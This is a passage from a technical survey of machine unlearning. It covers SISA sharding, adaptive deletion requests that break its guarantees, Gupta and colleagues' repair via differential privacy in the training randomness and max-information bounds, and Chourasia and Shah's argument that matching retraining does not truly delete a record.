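The parameter γ allows the bound to fail for some sequences of requests. With γ = 0.01, one run in a hundred may produce such a sequence, and the definition does not limit how badly the bound fails. The slack β, by contrast, applies within each sequence for which the bound holds. If the list of requests is fixed in advance, only one sequence can occur, so the bound must hold for it whenever γ is below 1.

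### SISA, and why it is exact for fixed requests

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) is the best-known method that adaptive requests defeat. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for models of any kind. The company splits its data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, sharing no information between them. It predicts by majority vote of the models. When someone leaves, the company retrains only the model whose shard held their record, which with 20 shards means retraining on about a twentieth of the data.

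Slicing saves further time. The company adds each shard's data to training one slice at a time and saves the parameters before each new slice. It can then restart training from the last copy saved before the deleted record was added.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions. Its top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses, also fell by about 19 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that drop to about two points.

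Bourtoule and colleagues require SISA to produce the same distribution of models as retraining. They reject differential privacy as a way to unlearn because a differentially private model keeps a small influence from every record, and they want a deleted record to have none.

SISA meets this standard if nobody chooses requests by looking at the model. Suppose the company rolls a die for each record to decide its shard. Deleting patient 12 discards one roll and leaves the others unchanged, so the remaining patients are spread over the shards exactly as if the company had rolled only for them. Each shard's model also has the distribution that fresh training on that shard would give. Gupta and colleagues prove that a close variant of SISA, in which a record may enter several shards or none, satisfies the guarantee with α = β = γ = 0 for every non-adaptive requester.

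If the company forces all shards to be the same size at the start, instead of assigning data to them by die roll, a few deletions can leave the shards more uneven than any fresh split would be. The match with retraining is then no longer exact, even for requests fixed in advance.

The proof also requires the deletion requests to be independent of the rolls. If people whose records landed in certain shards are more likely to request deletion, the remaining rolls no longer follow the distribution of a fair die.

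### The lookup-table counterexample

Gupta and colleagues show that this can destroy the guarantee completely, using a case simple enough to work out by hand. Every record appears in the dataset twice, with the same label. The company uses three shards, and each shard's "model" is a lookup table that returns the correct label for any record in its shard and "no answer" for any other record. The company publishes only the majority vote for each training record, not the tables or the shards.

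For three patients, the result might look like this:

| Patient | Shards holding the two copies | Output of tables 1, 2 and 3 | Majority vote | Requester's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 and 2 | label, label, no answer | correct | delete both copies |
| Ben | 3 and 3 | no answer, no answer, label | no answer | keep |
| Carla | 1 and 3 | label, no answer, label | correct | delete both copies |

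The vote is correct exactly when the two copies are in different shards, so the published predictions reveal which pairs share a shard. Two independent copies end up in different shards with probability 2/3, so the vote is correct for about two thirds of the records.

The requester deletes every record that the vote gets right. SISA removes these records from their shards and rebuilds the tables, but it doesn't move the other records. The only records left are pairs like Ben's, with both copies in one shard. Two of the three tables still return "no answer" for each pair, so accuracy on the remaining data is zero. If the company retrained from scratch, it would roll the die again for every copy. About two thirds of the remaining pairs would be split between shards, so accuracy would return to about two thirds.

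Let s be the number of surviving pairs, and let E be the event that both copies of every surviving record are in the same shard. Given these requests, E is certain after SISA's deletion. After retraining, each pair shares a shard with probability 1/3, so E has probability 3⁻ˢ. The guarantee would therefore require

$$1 \le e^{\alpha}\,3^{-s}+\beta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha \ge s\ln 3+\ln(1-\beta).$$

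With 30 pairs in the original dataset, about 10 survive, and α must be at least 10.7 if β = 1/4. With 300 pairs, about 100 survive, and α must be at least about 110. The guarantee requires a single α that works for every dataset, but any fixed α is too small for a large enough dataset.

A larger γ doesn't help, because almost every run goes wrong in this way. With 300 pairs, the chance that fewer than 50 survive is less than one in a million, and even 50 survivors would require an α of about 55. Gupta and colleagues state the result for any β and γ below 1/4, but the same argument works for any β and γ below 1 if the dataset is large enough.

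The company has followed SISA correctly, and the requester has seen only predicted labels. The guarantee fails because the company keeps the original split after the predictions have revealed something about it.

Because real datasets rarely contain every record twice and a lookup table is not a practical classifier, Gupta and colleagues also tested a less artificial version on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones. Each shard's model returned the label of the closest image in its shard, or no answer if none was close enough. This classifier was about 91% accurate on new images. The requester deleted randomly chosen images that the vote had classified correctly. Over 200 trials, with 200 or more deletions, accuracy on the remaining images fell below a chosen cutoff reliably more often than after retraining. This result is evidence against exact deletion, but not against a guarantee with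 a moderate α.

### The 2021 experiments on neural networks

Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA when it was used to train ordinary neural networks on three standard image datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They used two or six shards and published every shard's model, which does not affect SISA's guarantee for non-adaptive requests.

The attack exploits a network's tendency to be more confident about images it was trained on. For each training image, the requester guesses that it belongs to the shard whose model gives the correct label the highest confidence. The requester then deletes all images that seem to be in the first half of the shards, which is about half of the data. On CIFAR-10, the guesses were right 65.5% of the time with two shards (50% by chance) and 30.3% with six (about 17% by chance).

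After the company has handled the deletions, the test checks whether the targeted shards' models are less accurate on average than the others. Retraining uses a fresh random split, which favors no shard, so the targeted models should be less accurate in half of the trials. The researchers ran 300 trials in each setting, then repeated the experiment with random noise in the gradients during training. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of trials in which the targeted models were less accurate, along with the accuracy of the whole ensemble after deletion.

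| Data and number of shards | Share without noise | Accuracy without noise | Strongest noise tested | Share with that noise | Accuracy with that noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 0.947–0.987 | 44.8% | 0.3 | 0.493–0.607 | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 0.890–0.952 | 50.7% | 0.3 | 0.490–0.603 | 45.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | 0.976–0.999 | 82.6% | 1.0 | 0.497–0.610 | 76.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 | 0.819–0.899 | 84.9% | 0.75 | 0.477–0.590 | 81.0% |
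| MNIST, 2 | 0.927–0.976 | 96.2% | 1.6 | 0.497–0.610 | 94.9% |
| MNIST, 6 | 0.849–0.922 | 97.3% | 1.1 | 0.493–0.607 | 91.3% |

Without noise, every interval lies well above 0.5, so SISA's exact guarantee fails in all six settings. But the test cannot measure how large the failure is, because an event that has probability 0.5 under retraining can at most double in probability. Even a perfect attack would therefore rule out only values of α below ln 2, or about 0.69. For CIFAR-10 with two shards, the result rules out values below about 0.64 if β and γ are zero. The lookup tables are much stronger evidence of the failure's size because they rule out every α.

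With enough noise, all six intervals include 0.5, so the test no longer detects the attack. Gupta and colleagues see this as a sign that differential privacy may help even with far less noise than their theorems require. The noise lowered accuracy by about one to six percentage points. But it may not have removed the leak completely. On CIFAR-10 with two shards, the requester still guessed the right shard 55% of the time, and most of the interval from 0.493 to 0.607 lies above 0.5. A requester with a better way of guessing shards might still succeed.

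These results date from 2021 and come from small networks with two convolutional layers, trained on 6,000 or 8,000 images per shard. They don't show how well anyone could guess the shards of a large language model, or how well the attack would work if only a few people left. In the experiments with neural networks, the company also published each shard's model, but a real company might publish only the combined predictions.

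Adaptive requests can also lower the model's accuracy, even when the company retrains fully each time. Cianfarani and Cohen trained a larger network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000. When the requester chose images at random, accuracy after the last deletion was 83.2%. When the requester followed a fixed list that started with the images estimated to contribute most to accuracy, it was 81.6%. When the requester recalculated those estimates as the deletions went on, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

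No guarantee failed in that experiment, because every model was retrained. Cianfarani and Cohen also prove that, under full retraining, a requester who knows all the data and has unlimited computing power gains nothing from seeing the later models, because in principle they could have planned equally harmful deletions from the start. The drop from 81.6% to 62.7% therefore shows the value of a better method for choosing images, not necessarily of information the updated models revealed. The experiment suggests that the common tests with randomly chosen forget sets may overestimate accuracy, but it covers only one dataset and one type of network, with four trials per method.

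### Private training fails the same test

A company that trains with differential privacy and then leaves the model unchanged also fails the (α, β, γ) guarantee, even though it has no shards to reveal. The following example is a direct consequence of the definition, not a published result.

Suppose the dataset has n records, numbered 1 to n. The requester uses a hash function to turn the published parameters into one of these numbers, then asks for the record with that number to be deleted. The same parameters always give the same number, but the result is so sensitive to their last digits that all numbers are about equally likely.

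Suppose n is one million and the request is for record 417,302. In every run where this request comes in, the hash of the published model is 417,302, because the requester chose the record whose number matched the hash. The company doesn't change the model, so its hash is still 417,302 after the deletion. A model retrained without the record would have this hash only about once in a million runs.

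Now let E be the event that the model's hash matches the request, and let q be its probability under retraining. Differential privacy keeps q close to the original probability of 1/n, so it is at most e^ε/n + δ. Given the request, E is certain after deletion. The guarantee therefore requires 1 ≤ e^α q + β, and if δ is far below 1/n, this means

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \ln n-\varepsilon+\ln(1-\beta), \quad\text{approximately}.$$

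For a million records and small ε and β, α has to be about 13.8, so the guarantee only restricts tests that wrongly flag fewer than about one honest company in a million. γ doesn't help, because every possible request leads to the same problem. If the requester uses the hash to choose a list of ten records instead of one, α has to be about 138.

For a single request, α doesn't have to be much larger than this. If a request has probability p, then learning that it came in can multiply the probability of any event by at most 1/p. Setting aside the rarest requests, whose total probability is at most γ, the company can still prove a guarantee with

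$$\alpha = \varepsilon+\ln(n/\gamma), \qquad \beta = n\delta/\gamma.$$

With a million records and γ = 0.01, α is then about 18.4 plus ε. This is worth very little as evidence of deletion.

Stronger differential privacy does not solve the problem. Even if ε and δ are both zero, so that the model is a list of random numbers unrelated to anyone's data, α still has to be 13.8. Such a model contains nothing to delete, but the requests reveal something about the random numbers. Differential privacy for the records does not hide the training randomness, which Gupta and colleagues' repair for SISA has to protect.

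In one sense, the guarantee should fail here, because it is meant to stop an observer from finding out that the company did not retrain, and the match between the model and the request reveals this. But anyone who saved the old model can see that it hasn't changed, even without a hash. The definition leaves out this comparison because it takes only the requests as given, not the earlier models. The hash brings the comparison under the definition by putting information about the earlier model into the request.

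### What differential privacy still ensures

The privacy guarantee itself still holds. It compares training with a given record, say Carla's, to training without it. If the requester chooses records by hashing the model, the request is computed from the model. By the post-processing rule, the model and the request together are then as private as the model alone, with the same ε and δ.

The same is true if other patients decide whether to leave by comparing the model with their own records. Their records are identical in both cases, so their decisions still depend on Carla's data only through the model. The exception is Carla's own request. If only patients with a certain disease would want to leave, her request reveals something about her health, however private the model is.

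This protection applies to a record that someone picks before seeing the model. Whether they pick it before or after matters unless δ is far below 1/n. For example, the algorithm that publishes one of 100 records at random has only a 1% chance of exposing any particular patient, but a requester who waits for the result can always name the patient it exposed.

A broken (α, β, γ) guarantee can therefore be serious or harmless. In the lookup-table example, the adaptive requests leave the company with a model that is useless on the remaining data, where retraining would have produced a much better one. In the hashing example, the model is as accurate as before and reveals almost nothing about any record chosen in advance. The value of α is enormous in the first case and large in the second, but it does not indicate whether the failure is harmful.

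### Which methods withstand adaptive requests

Adaptive requests can exploit only the random choices that the company made before the request and still relies on afterwards. Retraining from scratch with new random choices therefore meets the guarantee against every requester, with all three parameters at zero. *Forget Unlearning* argues, however, that even retraining can expose deleted records. Cohen and colleagues say the concern is about algorithms designed to imitate retraining efficiently.

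Gupta and colleagues consider a method safe if it uses no randomness, or if it uses only randomness drawn after the request. Methods that correct a model and then add fresh noise, as in the work of Sekhari and colleagues, meet the second condition. Their safety is easiest to see when the company keeps a secret, noiseless copy of the model and starts each correction from it. If the company instead starts from the noisy model it published, people can base their next request on the old noise, and the proof has to account for this.

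Gupta and colleagues also list Guo and colleagues' certified removal method as safe, which seems to be a mistake. That method adds a random term to the loss before training, so the published model depends on that term, and so can the deletion requests of people who have seen the model. The hashing argument then applies with a small change. Removing a record moves the parameters slightly and predictably, so an observer who knows the data can work backwards from the corrected model to the original and check whether the original's hash matches the request. Retraining would draw a new random term, so the hash would rarely match.

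The two k-means algorithms of Ginart and colleagues are also in dispute. In an appendix, they call a method "robust" if it still matches retraining when an adversary can read everything the company has stored and choose deletions accordingly. Their algorithm that splits the data into parts is not robust, because the adversary can keep deleting points from the same part until the split no longer looks random. But it stays fast, because the size of the largest part depends only on the original random split.

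Ginart and colleagues consider their other algorithm, which rounds the group centres to a grid, robust but possibly slow, because an adversary who always deletes one of the starting centres forces a full retraining every time. Gupta and colleagues, however, count Ginart and colleagues' algorithms among those with no general guarantee against adaptive requests, because they depend on randomness from training. The hashing example supports Gupta and colleagues. The grid's position is random, and the algorithm keeps the same centres after most deletions, so if a requester picks a point by hashing the centres, the model left after the deletion will usually still match the request.

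## Restoring the guarantee by hiding the training randomness

Gupta and colleagues propose protecting a deletion method against adaptive requests by hiding the random choices the company made earlier and still relies on. They prove that if everything the company publishes is differentially private in the training randomness, then a guarantee that holds for requests fixed in advance also holds, with worse parameters, for requests that depend on what people have seen.

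### Privacy for the dice, not for the patients

Ordinary differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record. Here the patients' records stay fixed, and a list of random choices takes the place of the dataset. The list r = (r₁, …, r_m) contains the random choices that the company makes in training and later relies on, such as the die rolls that assign patients to shards. The published results are (ε, δ)-private in r if, for any two lists that differ in one entry, the probability of any event under one list is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ.

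Privacy in the training randomness is very different from privacy in the data. Suppose one hospital publishes every patient's name and diagnosis but nothing about the shards. The patients have no privacy, but the publication doesn't depend on the die rolls, so it is perfectly private in the training randomness, with ε = δ = 0, and Gupta and colleagues' theorem applies. Suppose a second hospital publishes only the die roll for each row number. The rolls are unrelated to anyone's diagnosis, so the patients' data stay perfectly private, but a requester can now delete everything in one shard, and the theorem doesn't apply.

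This is also why a model trained with ordinary differential privacy can still fail when requesters choose records by hashing its parameters. A separate theorem in *Forget Unlearning* does assume privacy of the records, but it applies to a different definition of deletion.

### Max-information

The proof needs a measure of how much the requests reveal about r. Gupta and colleagues take one from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), which addresses a problem in statistics. An analyst who looks at some results and then chooses the next test on the same data can easily find patterns that are not real, because the choice of test already depends on the data.

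Max-information measures how far two random quantities X and Y are from being independent. It compares the pair as it actually occurs with a pair X ⊗ Y whose members come from separate draws. The measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any event is more likely for the real pair, after setting aside a small probability ξ:

$$I^{\xi}(X;Y)=\ln\sup_{E:\,\Pr[(X,Y)\in E]>\xi}\frac{\Pr[(X,Y)\in E]-\xi}{\Pr[(X\otimes Y)\in E]}.$$

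If this is at most κ, then every event E satisfies

$$\Pr[(X,Y)\in E]\le e^{\kappa}\,\Pr[(X\otimes Y)\in E]+\xi,$$

which has the same form as differential privacy and the (α, β) guarantee.

In the earlier example, the requester deletes Anna's record if the model is P and Ben's if it is Q. The pair "P, Anna" occurs half the time, but would occur only a quarter of the time if the model and the request were drawn independently. The max-information between the model and the request is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69, with ξ = 0. For the requester who hashes the model to pick one of a million records, the max-information between the hash and the request is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. α had to reach these same values in the two examples.

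Differential privacy limits max-information. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, prove that if an algorithm is (ε, δ)-private in a list of m independent entries, its output and the list satisfy the bound with

$$\kappa=O\!\left(\varepsilon^2m+m\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}\right),\qquad \xi=e^{-\varepsilon^2m}+O\!\left(m\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}\right),$$

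where O hides constant factors. Group privacy would give κ = εm, since two lists can differ in all m entries. The new bound can be far smaller. With ε = 0.01 and 100,000 entries, εm is 1,000 and ε²m is 10. The gain comes from the independence of the entries, because what the output reveals about one entry partly offsets what it reveals about others. If the entries depend on each other, the bound can fail completely, and Rogers and colleagues construct a private algorithm that then gives away the whole list.

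### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a deletion procedure satisfies the (α, β, γ) guarantee for every non-adaptive requester, and that all the results published up to any round are together (ε, δ)-private in r. Gupta and colleagues' theorem says that the procedure then satisfies the guarantee for every requester, with parameters

$$\alpha'=\alpha+\kappa,\qquad \beta'=e^{\kappa}\beta+\sqrt{\xi},\qquad \gamma'=\gamma+\sqrt{\xi}.$$

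The proof, slightly shortened here, starts from the fact that the requester never sees r. Let u be the sequence of requests so far. The requester computes u from published results, so u is also (ε, δ)-private in r by the post-processing rule. The bound of Rogers and colleagues then applies to r and u.

That bound is an average over all the request sequences that might occur, whereas the guarantee has to hold for the one that did. For each sequence u, consider the largest value, over all sets F of random choices, of

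$$\Pr[r\in F\mid u]-e^{\kappa}\Pr[r\in F].$$

Collecting the worst F for each u gives a single event about the pair (r, u), so the max-information bound says that this excess averages at most ξ. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most ξ can exceed √ξ with probability at most √ξ. Except for sequences with total probability √ξ, which go into γ′, every set F therefore satisfies

$$\Pr[r\in F\mid u]\le e^{\kappa}\Pr[r\in F]+\sqrt{\xi}.$$

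In other words, someone who knows the requests can treat the old random choices as almost fresh.

Now take any event E about the models, and let F be the random choices for which the deletion procedure, given the requests u, ends with models in E. The left side of the inequality is the probability that the guarantee has to bound. On the right side, r no longer depends on u, as if somebody had written down the same requests before training. The non-adaptive guarantee therefore applies and bounds Pr[r ∈ F] by e^α times the probability of E under retraining, plus β. Substituting this gives

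$$\Pr[\text{models}\in E\mid u]\le e^{\alpha+\kappa}\,\Pr[A(D^t)\in E]+e^{\kappa}\beta+\sqrt{\xi}.$$

Splitting ξ into two equal factors is only a convenience. Any β and γ whose product is ξ would work, so a company could accept a larger γ in exchange for a smaller β. The factor e^κ matters more for a method that is already only approximate. If κ is 9.2, a non-adaptive β of one in a million becomes about 0.01.

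### Private votes from independent shards

Gupta and colleagues apply the theorem to a variant of SISA, whose guarantee for non-adaptive requests is exact. Ordinary SISA puts each record in exactly one shard, so the contents of each shard depend on the contents of the others. The max-information bound requires independent entries, so the variant samples each of the k shards independently, including each record with probability 1/k. All the randomness for one shard, including the randomness in training its model, counts as one entry of r, so m = k.

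Each record is in one shard on average, but with many shards about 37% of the records end up in none and 26% in two or more. The company can include records more often, at the price of retraining more models for each deletion. An adaptive requester might also try to find the record that sits in the most shards. With a million records, the exact binomial probabilities put that number at ten or fewer about 99% of the time. (The published running-time theorem gives about seven, but its proof takes the wrong root of a quadratic equation.)

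The company publishes only predictions, not the models or the shards, and chooses each prediction by a noisy vote. If v of the k models vote for a label, the company picks that label with probability proportional to e^(ε′v/2). Changing one shard's random choices changes at most one vote, so each prediction is ε′-private in r. The voting noise is not part of r, because the company discards it after each answer and no later model depends on it.

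Every prediction reveals a little more, so the company works with a total budget of (ε, δ). By a standard rule for adding up privacy losses, the budget covers

$$\left\lfloor\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon'^2\ln(1/\delta)}\right\rfloor$$

predictions. The first deletion request after the budget runs out triggers a full retraining with new random choices, which resets the budget. Predictions use up the budget, whereas deletions don't. If a popular service answers more predictions between two deletion requests than the budget allows, the company retrains everything at each deletion, and the method saves nothing over the baseline.

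### What the theorem gives in numbers

The constants in the theorem are hidden, but setting them to one and ignoring δ shows its general shape. The shard version then has

$$\alpha=\varepsilon^2k,\qquad \beta=\gamma=e^{-\varepsilon^2k/2}=e^{-\alpha/2}.$$

The ratio e^α is therefore 1/β², so the company can't make both α and β small. At α = 1, β and γ are both 0.61, so the bound may fail for most sequences of requests. Reducing β to 0.01 raises α to 9.2 and the ratio to 10,000. For β to be one in a million, the ratio has to be a trillion.

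The actual constants in the proof by Rogers and colleagues are worse. The leading terms of κ add up to about 80ε²m when ε is small, so α is several hundred when β is 0.01.

The next question is how many shards the company needs to answer 1,000 predictions within one budget. Suppose there are two labels and two thirds of the models vote for the right one. The right label leads by k/3 votes, so the noisy vote goes wrong with probability of at most e^(−ε′k/6). To keep this at 1%, the company needs k = 27.6/ε′ models. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, give a formula of the same form for the number of models in a private vote. Combining this with the budget gives, for q predictions,

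$$k=\frac{8\cdot 27.6^2\;q\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2k},$$

where the bottom of the fraction is fixed by the guarantee. For β = γ = 0.01 it is 9.2. The theorem multiplies √(δ/ε) by the number of shards, so δ has to be tiny, around 10⁻²⁹. The result is about 44 million shards, which is more than most datasets have records. If all the models always agreed, the company would still need about 5 million.

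A company with 1,000 shards has a budget of ε = 0.096, and each prediction uses 0.028 of it. The company can make three predictions before the next deletion request forces a full retraining. The resulting guarantee has an α of 9.2.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the constants they inherit from Rogers and colleagues, "in most realistic settings they will not give useful parameters", and they hope others will improve the constants.

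### Whether better bounds help

The link between α and β is not inherent in the approach. For pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues had already proved a bound in which ξ can take any value:

$$\kappa=\frac{\varepsilon^2m}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(2/\xi)}{2}}.$$

For β = γ = 0.01, ξ must be 0.0001. A company with k shards can then reach α = 1 by setting ε to 0.41/√k, and can make α as small as it likes by reducing ε further. Even the bound of Rogers and colleagues allows this in principle. *Stability is Stable* (2023) points out that their proof works for any value of a parameter t, and that α and β are linked only because they fixed t at ε√(2m).

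But under pure privacy, each of q predictions has a budget of only ε/q, whereas the rule for (ε, δ) budgets allows something closer to ε/√q. The number of shards therefore grows with the square of the number of predictions, and reaches 4.5 billion for 1,000 predictions at α = 1.

Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, have since provided what Gupta and colleagues were hoping for, a bound with explicit constants for (ε, δ)-privacy and a free choice of ξ. If ξ is larger than mδ, and ξ₀ is the difference between them, then

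$$\kappa\le\frac{\varepsilon^2m}{8}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(1/\xi_0)}{2}}+\frac{m\delta}{\xi_0}\,c,$$

where c is close to 1 when ε is small and m is large. They also show that no finite bound is possible if ξ is smaller than mδ. Their own purpose was to estimate how well privately trained models perform on new data, though they mention unlearning as another use. The bound fits the shard method directly, because the shards' random choices are independent and identically distributed.

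The table applies the three bounds to the same task of 1,000 predictions, with β = γ = 0.01, two labels and two thirds of the models in agreement. The pure bound simply adds the privacy losses, and the other two use Gupta and colleagues' budget formula.

| Bound on max-information | α | Shards needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers and colleagues, constants set to one | 9.2 | 44 million |
| Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, pure privacy | 9.2 | 110 million |
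| Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, pure privacy | 1 | 4.5 billion |
| Lampert and colleagues | 9.2 | 15 million |
| Lampert and colleagues | 1 | 1 billion |

The newer bound allows reasonable values of α and β together, even when the actual constants are included, but the company would need a thousand shards for every record in a dataset of a million records. Better constants in the max-information bound are unlikely to close that gap. Lampert and colleagues note that the growth with ε²m is known to be the best possible for private algorithms in general.

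For the voting, the budget formula in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) allows about four times as many predictions when ε is small. Using it would reduce the (ε, δ) figures in the table to about a quarter of their current values.

A larger reduction in shards is possible if most votes are clear. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) uses an existing technique that compares each vote with two noisy thresholds and uses the privacy budget only when the result lies between them, roughly when neither label has five eighths of the votes. Under Yan's conditions and the bound of Lampert and colleagues, about 20 million shards would be enough for α = 1, whether for a thousand predictions or a million, as long as no vote is close. This is still far too many for a typical dataset, and a requester who can choose the questions can try to use up the budget by looking for ones on which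 the models disagree.

Yan keeps the number of close votes small by requiring every model to agree with the answers already given to earlier close questions. The proof covers only linear classifiers when questions may depend on earlier answers. Requiring this agreement also looks unsuitable for deletion, because records that people later delete helped determine the earlier answers. The models would carry traces of those records, and retraining from scratch would not reproduce the constraint.

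These figures are upper limits from proofs that assume the worst case for every vote. A nearly unanimous vote reveals very little about any one shard, so a far smaller ensemble may well resist adaptive requests in practice. Gupta and colleagues' experiments with noise also suggest this, but a certificate requires a proof. For now, a company that wants a certificate covering adaptive requests would usually do better to retrain, or to choose a method that has no randomness from earlier training to hide.

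### Methods that need no repair

A method is safe without private voting if r is empty, because κ and ξ in the proof are then zero. Methods that use no randomness, such as exact updates to an average or a least-squares regression, meet this condition.

It is also true if the only randomness in the result comes after the request, as in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026). After the request, its method calculates how sensitive the model is given the remaining records, then sets the amount of noise and draws it.

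However, if a company starts its next correction from the noisy model it published, the old noise stays in the model. The method of Benarroch and colleagues does this, so their proof has to assume non-adaptive requests.

Gupta and colleagues also consider a method by Golatkar and colleagues safe. It trains a neural network on data that nobody will ever ask to delete, then fits a convex model to the users' data on top of that network. The randomness from the first stage survives every deletion, so the method is safe only if the retraining reference keeps the same pretrained network. If the reference repeated the first stage with new random choices, a requester could choose which records to delete by hashing the network, just as with a privately trained model.

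Gupta and colleagues list the work of Neel and colleagues as both safe and unsafe, presumably because it contains several algorithms. Whether each algorithm is safe depends on which old random choices the model still contains after a deletion.

| Method | Old randomness left after a deletion | Guarantee for adaptive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact update of a model trained without randomness | None | Yes |
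| Correction of a secret noiseless copy, then fresh noise | None | Yes |
| Fixed pretrained network with a convex model on top | Pretraining | Yes, if the reference keeps the same network |
| Correction of the published noisy model, as in Benarroch and colleagues | Earlier noise | Not covered by their proof |
| SISA | The split into shards and the training of unaffected models | No |
| Independent shards with private votes | The same, but hidden | Yes, with the parameters of the theorem |
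| Private training, model left unchanged | All of it | Only with a very large α |

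## The case that matching retraining does not delete a record

The repair by Gupta and colleagues keeps a model close to what retraining would give, even when people choose their deletion requests after seeing the model. Chourasia and Shah argue in *Forget Unlearning* that matching retraining is the wrong goal. When a record has shaped a published model, other people may react to that model by changing or withdrawing their own data. The effects of those reactions remain in the dataset after the record is deleted, so a model retrained on that dataset can reveal what the record was.

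The attacker sees only what the company publishes after the deletion, not the earlier models or the deletion requests, but knows how people tend to react. Suppose a model exposes one patient, and many members of that patient's ethnic group then ask for their records to be deleted. If a later model represents the group poorly, that hints to the attacker that the patient belonged to it.

### A sum that identifies a deleted number

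The simplest example is an algorithm that publishes the sum of three people's numbers. The attacker knows that the dataset is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves the dataset; otherwise, those with positive numbers do.

| Original data | Published sum | Numbers deleted | Numbers left | Sum after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
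| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 | −2 |

The company recomputes the sum exactly, so the result matches retraining with α = β = 0. Yet anyone can tell from the final sum alone whether the deleted number was −1 or 1.

The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it compares each row only with its own retraining reference, which is 2 in the first row and −2 in the second, while the attacker compares the two rows with each other. When requests are fixed in advance, the remaining data don't depend on the deleted record's contents, so the two-sided guarantee hides those contents. Here the remaining data do depend on them, so the guarantee no longer hides them.

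Ginart and colleagues' definition avoids the example by covering only requests that are independent of the model. Chourasia and Shah show that the example is allowed by the definitions of Guo and colleagues and of Sekhari and colleagues, which state no such condition.

### Copying a record before it goes

Gupta and colleagues wrote their definition for adaptive requests, but it has the same weakness. Chourasia and Shah prove this for a stricter version, which is two-sided and has no γ. An algorithm can satisfy it with α = β = 0, and an attacker can still identify the record deleted at step i with probability at least

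$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{i-3}$$

for any i above 3, from a single result published after the deletion.

The algorithm in the proof publishes the exact median of an odd number of distinct values and recomputes it after every request. Each request replaces one record with a new value, so the dataset keeps its size. Suppose there are 101 patients and the median age, 41, is Anna's. A request will replace her record at step i. At each step before that, a requester who has seen the median picks a different record at random and overwrites it with 41.

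Once the requester has overwritten the records of at least one younger and one older patient, removing Anna's record no longer changes the median. At that point, at most 49 ages are below 41, at most 49 are above it, and at least three are exactly 41. If a lower age replaces Anna's, at most 50 ages are below 41, so the 51st is still 41. The attacker reads Anna's age from the new median.

By step i, the requester has overwritten at least i − 2 records other than Anna's. The attack can fail only if those records were all on the same side of the median, which has a probability of at most 2 × (1/2)^(i−2). It therefore succeeds at least half the time at step 4 and at least 99.2% of the time at step 10.

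This proof assumes the requester can overwrite other people's records with anything, which few real services would allow. The sum example needs only ordinary deletions, but it assumes people follow a rule that is very convenient for the argument.

### A secret state that leaks over time

The second failure does not depend on anyone's reaction. Definitions such as those of Neel and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues allow a company to keep a secret state, and they apply to each published result separately. Chourasia and Shah point out that a deleted record can stay in that state and influence every later result, but too little in any one of them to break the guarantee.

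In their construction, the company publishes a noisy count of, for example, patients with a disease. It secretly tracks how many deleted patients had the disease and divides that number by the number of requests so far. It adds this fraction, which is always between 0 and 1, to the true count, along with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Each published count satisfies the guarantee with α = ε and β = 0, because the noise covers any shift of up to 1. But from then on, a deleted patient who had the disease shifts the count at each step j by 1/j. Each release can therefore change the odds that the patient had the disease by a factor of up to e^(ε/j), and because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so does the combined factor.

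Chourasia and Shah conclude that an attacker who sees enough releases can identify the record. Their construction does not quite show this, because the extreme odds may arise only in extremely rare outcomes. The information an attacker can expect to gain depends on the squares of the shifts, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. With ε = 1 and even starting odds, an attacker could guess the hundredth deleted record's value correctly at most about 52.5% of the time, even after infinitely many releases.

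The leak becomes real if the company instead keeps Anna's deleted 0 or 1 and adds it in full to every later count. With noise of scale 10, each release still satisfies the guarantee with α = 0.1. But averaging many releases cancels most of the noise and leaves Anna's value. After 10,000 releases, someone who knows the true counts would get her value wrong only about once in 5,000 attempts.

This is a flaw in the definitions, and it doesn't mean that every method that stores information leaks. SISA, for example, keeps old models but replaces any that were trained on the deleted record.

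### Closeness to something that never saw the record

Chourasia and Shah propose a definition with two requirements. The first is that the company keeps no secret state. It publishes each model in full and computes the next one from the current model, the dataset and the request.

Whether the company still has the remaining records makes a large difference. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal study a company that has only the model and the forget set. Two datasets can produce the same model, even though retraining after deleting the same records from both would produce very different models. A procedure that cannot distinguish the two datasets cannot come close to both retrained models and remain useful.

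The second requirement replaces the retraining reference. The model after a deletion has to be close to the output of some procedure that never saw the deleted record, and this need not be retraining. Write θᵢ for the model after step i, and D′ for the original dataset with the deleted record already replaced. For every requester and every step, there must be a procedure π such that

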